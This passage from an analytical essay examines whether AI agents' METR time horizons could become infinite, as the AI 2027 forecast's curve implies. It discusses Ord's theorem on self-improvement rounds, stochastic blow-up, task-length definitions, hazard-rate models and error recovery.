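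Even without a minimum length, rounds may shrink too slowly for growth to reach infinity at a finite date. According to Ord, Moravec found that a linear speedup of the machines doesn't produce a blow-up but a quadratic one does. If machines of the nth generation are n times as fast as the first and design time falls in proportion, the rounds shrink as 1/n and their total length is infinite. If the machines are n² times as fast, the rounds shrink as 1/n², and infinitely many fit into about 3.3 years when the first takes two years.

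The delays differ greatly between kinds of AI progress. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* says they are shortest in the software loop, where each round involves training new models, and longest in chip production, where each round involves building new factories. A minimum round length would therefore limit growth in chip production much sooner than growth in software.

### Doubling time and generation time

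The doubling time can shrink even if the generation time stays the same. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and each model helps build the next. The first round doubles capability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. Those rounds contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so the average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, 1.5 and then 0.75. By the tenth round it's under nine hours, although the company still takes six months to build each model.

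In this example, the time horizon stays finite at every date. The first doubling takes six months, the next two take three months each, the next four take one and a half months each, and so on. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but each group adds six months to the total, so infinitely many doublings take an infinite amount of time.

Doubling time depends on both how much each round achieves and how long it takes, but infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training.

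### Does this apply to time horizons?

Ord's theorem is about loops in which AI improves AI, and the AI 2027 curve contains no such loop. Its doublings speed up because the forecast assumes that longer time horizons are easier to extend, not because AI helps with the research.

The later version of the model measures how much effective compute has to increase for each doubling of the horizon, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite increase. An infinite horizon therefore doesn't require infinitely many rounds of self-improvement. Suppose the horizon becomes infinite at 10,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold each year. It would reach that level in four years, after a finite number of ordinary training runs. A minimum time for building each AI model could delay the one with an infinite horizon but wouldn't prevent it.

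However, developers release models one at a time. Suppose a new model came out every two and a half months, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and each matched the AI 2027 curve exactly. The model released 40 months after March 2025 would have an 80% horizon of about 240 work-years. The next, at 42.5 months, would have a horizon of about 23,000 work-years, and the one at 45 months would need an infinite horizon.

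A forecaster who follows the curve to infinity must therefore assume either that releases become more frequent without limit or that one model makes an infinite gain. Ord's theorem assumes finite gains, so it doesn't rule out an infinite one. An infinite gain in computing speed would be absurd, but Ord allows that a time horizon could become infinite if an agent stopped failing at the kinds of tasks being measured.

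The theorem does apply to the other part of the forecast, where AI speeds up AI research. If that research happens in rounds with a minimum length, this feedback can bring an infinite horizon forward but can't produce one by itself. It still has a large effect on the dates. The AI Futures Project reported in its December 2025 update that improvements to its model had moved its median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, mainly because it modeled AI research automation better.

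A growing horizon may not shorten the rounds much either. Ord points out that a horizon measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, not how fast it completes them. An agent that can complete a ten-year task doesn't necessarily help a company train its next model sooner.

### Random variation

The results so far assume smooth growth, but with random shocks the infinity may come much later or never. Kendiukhov simulated dA/dt = kA² with random shocks whose typical size also grew with A². With one choice of constants, growth without shocks reached infinity after 25 periods. With shocks, it took anywhere from about 25 to 200 periods, and some runs had not reached infinity when the simulation ended at period 200.

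For a closely related equation, the mathematician Xuerong Mao and co-workers proved the stronger result that any noise of this kind, however small, prevents the blow-up with probability 1, as Góra explains in *Population explosion suppressed by noise*. When x blows up, 1/x reaches zero, but the noise pushes 1/x away from zero, and this push grows without limit as 1/x shrinks. The same push appears in Kendiukhov's equation, so the explosions in those simulations must be very high peaks or errors from calculating in discrete time steps. Góra found that simulations of such equations can diverge even when the exact solution doesn't.

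When the size of a shock depends on x, the result depends on which value of x is used, because x changes during the shock. Itô's rule uses the value just before the shock, while Stratonovich's in effect averages the values before and after it. The protective push exists only under Itô's rule. *Non-explosion by Stratonovich noise for ODEs* (Maurelli, 2020) proved that in one dimension, an equation that blows up without noise still does so with probability 1 under a broad class of Stratonovich noise. *Long-time behaviour of a nonlocal stochastic fractional reaction–diffusion equation* (2026) found that in a model of tumor growth, noise correlated over time doesn't remove the blow-up and can make it more likely.

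For the AI 2027 curve, even Itô's rule removes the infinity only if the shocks grow faster than the horizon. If a typical shock stays a fixed percentage of the horizon, the horizon can still become infinite at a finite but random date.

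## Does human working time still measure anything for tasks of centuries?

On the AI 2027 curve, the horizon passes a thousand work-years in August 2028, four months before it becomes infinite. Nobody has spent a thousand years on a task, so it isn't obvious what an agent with that horizon could do.

titotal imagined an immortal computer science graduate who works for a thousand years with full internet access, but with no help from other people or from a language model. titotal first concluded that an AI able to do such tasks with 80% reliability would be a superintelligence. Someone then pointed out that some existing software already has a thousand person-years of work in it, and titotal changed the verdict to "extremely powerful".

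The thought experiment sets no limit on how long the AI may take. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland counts an AI as succeeding only if it is at least as efficient as a person. By that rule, an AI that took 900 years to finish the graduate's task would pass, though it would be hardly more impressive than the graduate. An AI that finished in a week would be vastly more powerful, but both AIs could have a thousand-year horizon.

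### One worker's years and a team's years

The graduate's thousand years are one person's working time, while the thousand years in existing software are the combined labor of a team, such as 500 people working for two years each.

At 2,000 working hours a year, a forty-year career is 80,000 hours. The last column of the table assumes that the work divides perfectly.

| Amount of work | Hours | Forty-year careers | People needed to finish in two years |
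|---|---|---|---|
| Ten work-years | 20,000 | a quarter | 5 |
| Forty work-years | 80,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 125 work-years | 250,000 | about 3 | 63 |
| A thousand work-years | 2,000,000 | 25 | 500 |

The third row is included because, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland later estimated that an automated coder needs a horizon of 125 years, which is longer than any person could work.

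A team's total labor is a poor guide to how long one person would need. A lone worker would save the time that teams spend on meetings but would have to learn every specialty involved. If 500 people could work on a program in parallel for two years, much of the project must have consisted of separate pieces, which METR would count as separate, shorter tasks. The longest single task may have been keeping the whole design consistent, which took the full two years. A group of agents with two-year horizons might be able to build the same program if they coordinated as well as the people did.

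Existing software therefore shows that a large organization can complete a thousand person-years of labor, but not that any task has a baseline time of a thousand years.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) separates working time from the number of people working. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Ngo calls an AI a t-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts get time t for each task. A (t, n)-AGI outperforms any group of n people working together for time t. A thousand person-years could mean 500 people working for two years or one person working for a thousand years, but only the first arrangement could be tested.

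### The human-relative and intrinsic readings

Even for a single worker, a task's length can mean two things. It can be the time that successful people take (the human-relative reading), or it can stand for the task's own difficulty, such as the number of steps it requires (the intrinsic reading). *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that METR's eight-hour tasks have more steps than its three-second tasks and are also harder, so the measured trend mixes the two.

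On the intrinsic reading, every horizon is finite, because for any agent some task needs more steps or a deeper idea than it can manage. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, breaks long tasks into sequential steps and adds up the surprisal (negative log probability) of each, which is equivalent to multiplying the chances of getting through each step. If every step carries a one-in-a-million chance of an error that the agent can't recover from, it has a 50% chance of completing about 693,000 steps. An error rate ten times lower allows ten times as many steps, but only a rate of zero would remove the limit.

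That conclusion depends on what counts as success. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* gives the example of programming a video game with many levels. If every level has to work, a long enough game will almost certainly contain a fatal error, but if only 80% have to work, adding levels needn't make failure more likely.

Kwa and colleagues argue that an AGI has an infinite 50% horizon if it can complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least 50%. They add that this "does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI". On this human-relative reading, a problem that no human could ever solve has no length, so failing at it doesn't lower the horizon.

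titotal had another objection, which treats an infinite horizon as the ability to do a task that takes a person infinitely long. People could accomplish a lot in Graham's number of years, titotal wrote, referring to a finite number far too large to write out, so it seemed unreasonable for horizons to go to infinity. But no task has to be infinitely long. A 50% horizon is infinite if there is no finite length beyond which the success rate stays below 50%, just as there is no largest whole number even though every whole number is finite.

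### Can a finite machine have an infinite horizon?

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that an infinite horizon is incoherent because even a godlike superintelligence would be a finite system. Its horizon might grow from ten years to ten thousand, but it would always be finite. The physicist gave the example of moving n one-kilogram blocks by one meter. Each extra block takes more energy, so an infinite horizon would seem to require infinite energy. The physicist added that chess engines are far better than grandmasters but still don't solve infinitely long puzzles.

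One of the forecast's authors replied with a toy model of how people and AI perform over time. Suppose a person's output on a project after t days is t, and an AI's is 10 + 0.5t. The person catches up on day 20, so the AI's horizon is 20 days. If the AI's daily rate rises to 0.9, the person catches up on day 100. At a rate of 1 or more, the person never catches up, so the AI's horizon is infinite even though its output on any given day is finite. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* similarly argues that infinity can be a problem for physical quantities but not for an abstract one, such as the set of task lengths at which AI outperforms people.

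I'm persuaded by neither side completely, but the reply is right about the logic.

A person also needs more energy to move more blocks, and an AI that gets the same energy per block can match the person for any n. Each n is finite, so the AI never needs an infinite supply. Similarly, a chess engine that solves at least 80% of puzzles at every grandmaster solving time has an infinite 80% horizon on the human-relative reading, even if it can't solve some positions.

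The objection does hold for an agent with a fixed amount of memory, computing time or energy. Such an agent fails at any task that needs more, so its horizon can be infinite only if its resources grow with the task.

Extra resources may not help either. The physicist argued that success tends to rise with the logarithm of the computing power spent and then levels off, unlike the straight lines in the toy model. Kwa and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, when most of the models they tested stopped improving long before they reached the limit on the text they could process. If an AI's output levels off while a person's keeps rising, the person eventually overtakes it. But people have limits too, so knowing that an AI has one isn't enough to tell which of them is ahead on very long tasks.

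### Timing only the people who succeed

On the human-relative reading, a task's length depends on whose times count, and METR counts only the times of people who finished. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, gave an extreme example in which only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is 3,000 times as likely to succeed as a randomly chosen person, but its 50% horizon on such tasks is still less than an hour.

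Lifland answered that METR's tasks hadn't involved failures on that scale. Failures were still common, with only 286 of 558 human attempts at tasks from METR's two harder collections succeeding. On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because many had causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. They acknowledge that leaving them out makes long tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates what AI can do.

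The effect can be large. Suppose each hour of searching for a bug has a 1% chance of finding it, and people stop after eight hours, the most that METR paid for. About 8% find it, and the geometric mean of the successful times is under four hours. If everyone kept going until they found it, the geometric mean would be about 58 hours.

Lifland prefers a definition of the second kind. It assumes that someone typical for the job always finishes eventually, if necessary by trying every possible strategy. This removes the bias towards quick successes, but it gives some tasks lengths greater than the age of the universe. It also brings the human-relative reading closer to the intrinsic one, because a sufficiently hard task counts as very long even if no real person could finish it.

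Measuring a task's length only by successful attempts becomes more misleading as tasks get longer. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before proving it, so it would be a seven-year task under METR's rule, even though other mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than three centuries. An AI that succeeded at half of all such problems could have a finite horizon and still be better than any mathematician in history.

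*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore compares AI with people's actual reliability. It defines the horizon as the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the curve for METR's human testers. The testers' 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, and the curve fitted to their results implies a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks.

By this measure, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 440 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 444 billion minutes, or 3.7 million work-years. Opus 4.5's curve is almost as shallow as the testers', so the two cross only at this extreme length, where both have roughly one chance in 200,000 of succeeding. The essay warns against taking the figure literally. If the testers had succeeded at half of the 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would have been 36 minutes. Because the result can change this much with the testers' motivation,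 it isn't yet a reliable guide to the agent.

### Tasks that nobody has timed

The human attempts in Kwa and colleagues' original data total 2,529 hours, or about 15 work-months. At $143.61 an hour, their figure for a software engineer's pay, one attempt at a career-long task would cost $11.5 million. An attempt at a thousand-year task would cost $287 million, and its time would count only if it succeeded. Kwa and colleagues also note that realistic difficult tasks often have success criteria too complex for a program to check.

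A task that takes centuries might not have a stable goal either. Someone who wrote software for a thousand years would outlive many generations of computers and users. A program built to the original specification would probably be useless by the time it was finished, and if the specification changed along the way, the work would be a series of shorter tasks with no agreed end.

It is also unclear how hard such tasks would be. As *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out, a very long task could be routine programming with many parts or the proof of a difficult theorem, and METR could choose how hard to make new long tasks. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, long tasks are much easier to write than hard ones, so difficulty may level off as test suites get longer. Measured horizons could then rise sharply because the longest tasks were tedious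 rather than hard.

Lifland argues that long horizons are easier to extend, and gives the step from 100-year tasks to 500-year ones as an example. It is plausible that this step is easy if the longer tasks are more of the same work, but much less so if they take 500 years because they need an idea that people rarely have.

### When the longest human task is finite

The longest task that anyone has completed alone can't have taken much more than a career, or 80,000 hours. The physicist's limit for software is lower, at ten work-years, on the assumption that engineers spend a quarter of a forty-year career programming. If an agent succeeds often enough at tasks of every length up to the limit, its horizon could be called unbounded in two different senses.

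In the weaker sense, an infinite horizon means that the agent succeeds at tasks of every length that exists. Lifland's main argument for infinite horizons requires only this sense. Lifland expects some AI to eventually be a heavy favorite against the best human at nearly every task, which would put its success rate close to 100% at all lengths. No result on a human task could then distinguish its horizon from one of a million years.

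In the stronger sense, the agent would also succeed at longer tasks if there were any. That extrapolation could be false. For example, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error at each step would usually complete a task of 100,000 steps but almost never one of ten million.

Kwa and colleagues argue that if anyone builds an AGI, its infinite horizon will make the long-term trend faster than exponential. This doesn't follow if "infinite" has the weaker sense that an agent can do every task a person can finish in a career. An agent's horizon has to double a little over 18 times to grow from 15 minutes to 80,000 hours, and at a constant 4.5 months per doubling, it would get there in early 2032. Its growth up to then would be purely exponential, even if we called the horizon infinite from that day on.

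## What would make an agent's time horizon infinite?

An agent's 50% horizon is infinite if its success rate stays above 50% however long the tasks get. This can't happen on the logistic curve that METR fits, p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), as long as β is positive. The success rate p then falls as the task length t grows, and because log t grows without limit, p eventually drops below any threshold. A very capable agent therefore has a very large but finite horizon h.

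An infinite horizon needs a success curve of another shape. The curve could rise with task length, stay flat above the threshold, or fall for a while and then level off above it. For example, with t in hours, suppose

p = 0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + t)

An agent with this curve completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 73% of ten-hour tasks and just over 70% of thousand-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is two hours and its 50% horizon is infinite. METR's headline figures use the 50% horizon and the AI 2027 forecast uses the 80% horizon, so whether an agent's horizon is infinite could depend on which convention is used.

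### Passing every task in the suite

An estimated horizon can also be infinite because the test was too easy. A larger h makes every success more probable under the fitted curve, so if an agent succeeds at every task, no finite h fits best and the estimate grows without limit. A penalty on extreme values, which Kwa and colleagues include in their fit, may keep the estimate finite, but then the size of the penalty determines the estimate.

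A perfect score on a set of tasks is only limited evidence that an agent can do longer ones. Suppose an agent passes 20 out of 20 different tasks that each take people 30 hours. An agent with a true success rate of 86% at that length would do this about one time in twenty. If its chance of failing is the same in every hour of a task, its success rate falls to 50% at about 138 hours, which is less than a working month.

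Broken tasks can also make the time horizon falsely infinite. If the agent fails a few faulty short tasks and passes all the long ones, the fitted curve may slope upwards, as if the agent got better as tasks got longer.

### Failure as a rate per hour

The same conditions are easier to work with as a failure rate per hour of work, where the hours are those a person would need. To finish a task, the agent has to get through each stretch of it in turn. The chances of getting through the stretches multiply, so the failure rates add up:

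p(t) = e^(−R(t))

Here R(t) is the accumulated failure rate, the sum of the hourly rates over the whole task. The success rate is 50% when R reaches ln 2, or about 0.693, and 80% when R reaches 0.223.

With a constant rate of 0.1 per hour, R reaches ln 2 after 6.9 hours. As with a constant chance of error per step, a lower rate gives a longer horizon, but only a rate of zero gives an infinite one.

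For the 50% horizon to be infinite, R must stay below ln 2 however long the task is, so the rate must fall quickly. If the rate is 0.2 in the first hour and halves every hour after that, R approaches 0.4 and success levels off at e^(−0.4), or 67%. The 50% horizon is then infinite, but the 80% horizon is an hour and 14 minutes.

If every rate in that example is twice as high, the total is 0.8, success levels off at 45%, and the 50% horizon is just under three hours. Between these two cases, the horizon jumps to infinity. With a first-hour rate of 0.35, success levels off at 49.7% and the 50% horizon is six hours and 45 minutes. With a first-hour rate of 0.345, success levels off at 50.2% and the horizon is infinite, though nobody using the agent would notice the difference. So when the success curve levels off, an agent with a horizon of a few hours may need only a small improvement to reach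 an infinite one.

A falling failure rate doesn't by itself make the time horizon infinite. If the rate is 0.1 in the first hour, half that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the rates add up to a total that grows without limit, just as doubling times that shrink in this way do. The 50% horizon is then about 574 hours. METR's logistic curve also gives a finite horizon, because its failure rate on long tasks falls in the same way, as roughly β/t.

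R can never go down, so no pattern of failure rates can make success more likely on longer tasks. That would require long tasks to be easier than short ones in some way.

### How real agents fail

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, equal to its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

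If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25 (15 minutes to 59 minutes). Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

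Human testers did better on long tasks than a constant rate of failure per hour predicts. They had a 50% success rate on tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant rate implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the idea of a constant failure rate because of a reanalysis of METR's data with Weibull curves, which have the form p = e^(−(t/s)^k). When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but their k was about the same as that of older models.

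The difference is large on long tasks. At ten times the 50% horizon, a constant failure rate gives a success rate of 0.1%, a k of 0.6 gives about 6%, and a k of 0.37 gives about 20%. But for any positive k, (t/s)^k grows without limit as tasks get longer, so all these curves still fall toward zero, and even agents whose failure rates fell as steeply as people's would have finite horizons.

It is also doubtful that the failure rate falls within a task. Ord warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling rate. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 0.01 per hour on half of all tasks and 1 per hour on the other half. It succeeds at 68% of one-hour tasks, 45% of ten-hour tasks and 41% of twenty-hour tasks. Although the failure rate is constant within each task, success drops steeply and then slowly, because by ten hours the agent has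 failed almost all the hard tasks and only easy ones are left.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that most measured success curves are consistent with both explanations. A curve that falls in the usual way is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works. If the rate is constant within a task, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task should equal the chance of succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. If the rate falls within a task, the second hour of the long task is safer than a fresh first hour, so the success rate on the two-hour task should be higher than the chance of two short successes. Zhao applied a test of this kind to METR's public data and found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five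 strongest models in the older of two data releases, including o3 and GPT-5, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, this finding depended on which tasks Zhao included and disappeared for tasks with measured human times.

Zhao's test has to assume that a two-hour task is a one-hour task continued, and METR's data can't show whether that is right. A failure rate that appears to rise could just mean that longer tasks are harder per hour. Still, real agents seemed to be recovering from their mistakes because their failure rate appeared to fall, and that evidence is now weak.

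A mixture of tasks can also make the horizon infinite, even without recovery. If the agent never fails on 60% of the tasks at every length, its success curve can't fall below 60%, and its 50% horizon is infinite. Agents tend to be consistent from one attempt to the next. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. But consistency on tasks of a few hours doesn't show that the share of reliable tasks would be as high at a thousand hours.

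### The argument from general ability

Kwa and colleagues argue in a short passage in an appendix to METR's March 2025 paper that an AGI would have an infinite horizon. The argument applies to any success rate that the AGI reaches on every task experts can do, and it implies that the trend's asymptote falls on the date the AGI is deployed.

The conclusion follows because, under the premise, the success curve never drops below that rate. But the premise is very demanding. Experts "can" do a task if one of them has done it once, so the AGI would need to reach the same rate even on tasks where most experts fail.

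The AI Futures Project expects such an AI eventually, on the assumption that people are nowhere near the limit of coding ability. The group considers three shapes for that AI's success curve:

- Success rises with task length, the reverse of the pattern in today's agents.
- Success falls with task length but levels off above 80%.
- Success falls below 80%, but only on extremely long tasks.

The 80% horizon is infinite in the first two cases and finite in the third. The group thinks the first two are substantially more likely, but doesn't dismiss the third.

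The group's definition of success makes a rising curve less strange than it sounds. The AI must finish as quickly as the median person at the company who does similar work, and it must use no more than its share of computing power. If one coder in a thousand would work on the task, the AI gets a thousandth of the computing power set aside for automated coding. METR's paper sets neither requirement.

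Both allowances grow with the task. Suppose an AI with that share of the computing power works 30 times as fast as a coder. It can do 30 hours' worth of human work on a one-hour task and 30,000 hours' worth on a thousand-hour task. It can use the surplus to check its work and start again when something goes wrong. A longer task gives the AI more places to fail but also more time for repairs, and the shape of the curve depends on which grows faster. However, a solution that arrives late or costs too much counts as a failure.

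### A coder running a hundred times faster

To see which shape is likely, the AI Futures Project imagines human coders sped up 100 times. If their performance never varied, they would complete all the same tasks as at normal speed, only sooner, and their horizon would be infinite.

Real coders sometimes have bad luck and pursue an approach that leads nowhere. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. The sped-up coder has time for 100 attempts, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^100:

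| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 22% | over 99.99% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 1.6% | 80% |
| 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

The coder's 80% horizon is infinite if p is at least 1.6% at every task length. The group expects a superintelligence to be more like a coder sped up a million times, for whom a p of at least 1.6 in a million would be enough.

The question is then whether p has a floor. The curve for METR's testers falls to 22% at 16 hours, and if it kept the same shape, it would reach 1.6% at about 1.7 work-years. A million attempts would extend the 80% horizon to roughly 50 million work-years. That horizon is practically infinite for forecasting, but it belongs to the third shape, not the second. The group's best guess is that luck evens out over long tasks, so the sped-up coder does better on them, but the group isn't confident about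 this.

The attempts also have to be independent, and averaging p over many tasks can hide that they aren't. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success on one task in ten, and the coder always fails on the other nine because it lacks an essential idea. On average, an attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The formula gives an 87% chance of success within 100 attempts, but the true figure is 10%, because more attempts don't help with the other nine tasks.

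Today's agents may be in a similar position. GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, but with about eight attempts per task, those failures rule out only success rates above roughly 31%. It might solve some of those tasks within a hundred attempts and never solve others, but eight attempts are too few to tell which are which. A coder would do better than the formula predicts if they learned from each failure, and worse if they kept making the same wrong assumption.

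The coder must also recognize success. If an attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the coder has no way to check, 100 attempts are no better than one. Suppose a check passes every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. The first solution that passes is correct only 29% of the time. To reach 80% with 100 attempts, the coder needs a check that passes no more than about one wrong solution in 400.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that all the models they examined often had difficulty telling whether their solutions were correct when they lacked clear feedback, such as tests or a script that checks answers. In a sample of 32 failures by OpenAI's o1, half came from abandoning the task too early, for example by submitting an answer without checking it.

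Thinking faster also doesn't speed up every part of a long task. If a project depends on an experiment that takes a week, a coder who thinks 100 times faster still has to wait a week for the result.

### Recovering from mistakes when work is easy to check

Some software tasks do come with good checks. Redwood Research's spring 2026 essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) describes how agents use them. The agent writes a set of tests, then improves its program against them until its budget runs out. A mistake usually shows up as a failed test, and the agent fixes it. Several AIs can write tests separately, so that an error in one set doesn't ruin the project. The essay argues that an agent with enough generality and error recovery "can just keep noticing and recovering from its mistakes", which allows an infinite horizon.

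In a simple model, an agent introduces errors at random, one every ten hours on average, and takes three hours on average to find and repair each. The average number of unrepaired errors rises and then levels off at 0.3. The chance that none remain when the agent hands in its work levels off at e^(−0.3), or 74%, whether the task takes a hundred hours or a hundred thousand. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore infinite, although its 80% horizon is only about four hours.

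If one error in a hundred escapes every test, the missed errors accumulate at a rate of one every thousand hours, and the 50% horizon drops from infinity to about 400 hours, or less than two and a half working months. Recovery gives an infinite horizon only if the agent eventually finds every fatal error, or if the ones it misses become rare quickly enough as the work goes on. This may get harder as the program grows, because there is more to test and an error can take longer to find.

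The essay's estimates for real agents show a similar gap between horizons at different success rates. It tentatively puts the 50% horizon of publicly available models, as of March 2026, between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. That is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. By the end of 2026, it expected the 50% horizon to be years to decades, but the 90% horizon to be only hours or days.

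These estimates came partly from two projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, after one or two hours of human guidance and with some reminders to keep going. That is impressive evidence of error recovery, but it measures progress on a task, and a time horizon counts only completed tasks. The essay also explains that its success rates mostly reflect some tasks being harder for the AI than others, rather than random failure on a given task. Error recovery alone won't help an agent with a task it doesn't know how to do.

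The argument is weaker outside such tasks, because an agent can't recover from a mistake it doesn't notice. Redwood Research found that agents had poor judgment about which ideas to pursue and sometimes considered bad work good.

### Better than people, but with a finite horizon

The AI Futures Project summarizes its case by saying that AIs much more capable than people would be better than people at tasks of every length, and so would have infinite horizons. But METR bases horizons on how often agents succeed, not on whether they beat people. People often fail, so an agent could be better than people at every length and still have a finite horizon.

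The testers' own 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, so an agent could beat them at every task length and still have a finite horizon.

An agent could have 100 times the testers' odds of success on tasks of every length and still have a finite time horizon. On tasks where the testers succeed half the time, this agent would succeed 99% of the time. If the testers' curve keeps its shape, the agent's 50% horizon is about four work-years, and its 80% horizon is less than four working months. Its success rate still falls towards zero as tasks get longer, because the testers' rate does too.

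Kwa and colleagues think their payment scheme made the testers' horizon artificially low, and testers with better incentives might have a curve that levels off. Lifland prefers to define task length so that a typical worker always finishes eventually. Under that definition, people never fail, so an agent that reliably matches them has an infinite horizon. Whether an agent that is better than people has an infinite horizon therefore depends on how one treats the people who don't finish.

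### An infinite time between failures

Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, a standard measure of a machine's reliability. An infinite horizon then corresponds to 100% reliability on a narrow set of tasks, which can be unremarkable. Multiplying two numbers with millions of digits by hand would take a person many lifetimes, but an ordinary computer program does it correctly every time. Its time horizon on multiplication is limited only by the computer's memory.

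If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its 50% horizon is ln 2 divided by that rate, so the horizon becomes infinite when the rate reaches zero. Suppose the failure rate starts at 0.004 per hour and falls by 0.001 each year. The horizon rises from 173 hours to 231, 347 and 693, and becomes infinite after four years. Each doubling takes less time than the last, even though the failure rate falls by the same amount every year.

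Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of units rather than the thing being measured. For example, someone walking past the North Pole in a straight line at a steady pace crosses lines of longitude faster the closer their path runs to the pole. There is no limit to how fast they can cross them, but nothing unusual happens to the walker. Similarly, an agent's time horizon can become infinite without any sudden change in the agent.

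A real agent probably won't reach a failure rate of exactly zero, even on narrow tasks. But its 50% horizon would also be infinite if its success rate levelled off above 50% as tasks got longer, which is much easier to achieve. An agent that completes 70% of tasks at every length has an infinite 50% horizon, even though it fails the other 30%. Its mean time to failure is also infinite, but that is an even easier standard to meet. If just 1% of an agent's attempts would never fail, the mean is infinite, even though the 50% horizon could be a few minutes.

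## Can evidence show whether, or when, horizons will become infinite?

If some future AI will have an infinite time horizon, and a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build it, then the curve of horizon against effective compute must go vertical somewhere. The AI Futures Project draws this conclusion from its case for superintelligent coders, and the logic is sound. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Forecasters also need to know when this will happen, which can't be worked out from this argument alone.

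### An infinity somewhere on the curve

The inference doesn't determine the date of the infinity, or how long beforehand the curve starts to bend. For example, the horizon could follow an exponential that starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and doubles every 4.5 months, multiplied by 1/(1 − t/t*), where t is the number of years since March 2025 and t* is 20. After ten years, the exponential would have doubled nearly 27 times and the extra factor would have added one more doubling, which no benchmark would detect. The horizon would still become infinite in 2045. Any other value of t* would fit the inference equally well.

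The AI Futures Project grants that growth could stay close to exponential until just before horizons became infinite, but thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely. In the AXRP interview, Lifland called an exponential that suddenly hits an asymptote "kind of weird". Lifland expects success curves to flatten gradually as agents get better at long projects, which would speed up the horizon's growth well before it became infinite.

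METR's logistic curve can produce a gradual approach of this kind. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 succeeds at about 98% of one-minute tasks. Suppose that success rate stays fixed while β falls steadily to zero over four years. The horizon doubles in the first six months. After two years β has halved, and the horizon is 240 hours, or six working weeks. After three years it is more than 1,700 work-years, and after four it is infinite.

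But steady improvement can also make an agent's 50% horizon jump from hours to infinity, if its success rate on ever-longer tasks goes from levelling off just below 50% to levelling off just above. Whether the horizon suddenly becomes infinite depends on how success rates change at task lengths nobody has tested. Lifland's expectation is reasonable, but it's a guess about those rates, and even if it's right, it doesn't imply a date.

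The AI Futures Project also sketches an argument for people who think a superintelligence's horizon would be huge but finite. They could forecast the arrival of superintelligence by other methods, guess that its horizon would be a million work-years, and check whether exponential growth would reach that horizon by the forecast date. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months, it reaches a million work-years in mid-2037. Anyone who expects such an AI in 2032 would therefore have to assume faster growth. But the date comes from the other forecast, and the measured horizons only show that exponential growth would be too slow to meet it.

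### Judging how hard the next doubling will be

Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, asked why the curve should go to infinity in 2027 rather than 2053. Lifland replied that this was perhaps the method's biggest limitation, since it is very hard to set the shape of the curve. Lifland said the forecasters had more or less picked a d of 0.9 for the original forecast because it seemed reasonable.

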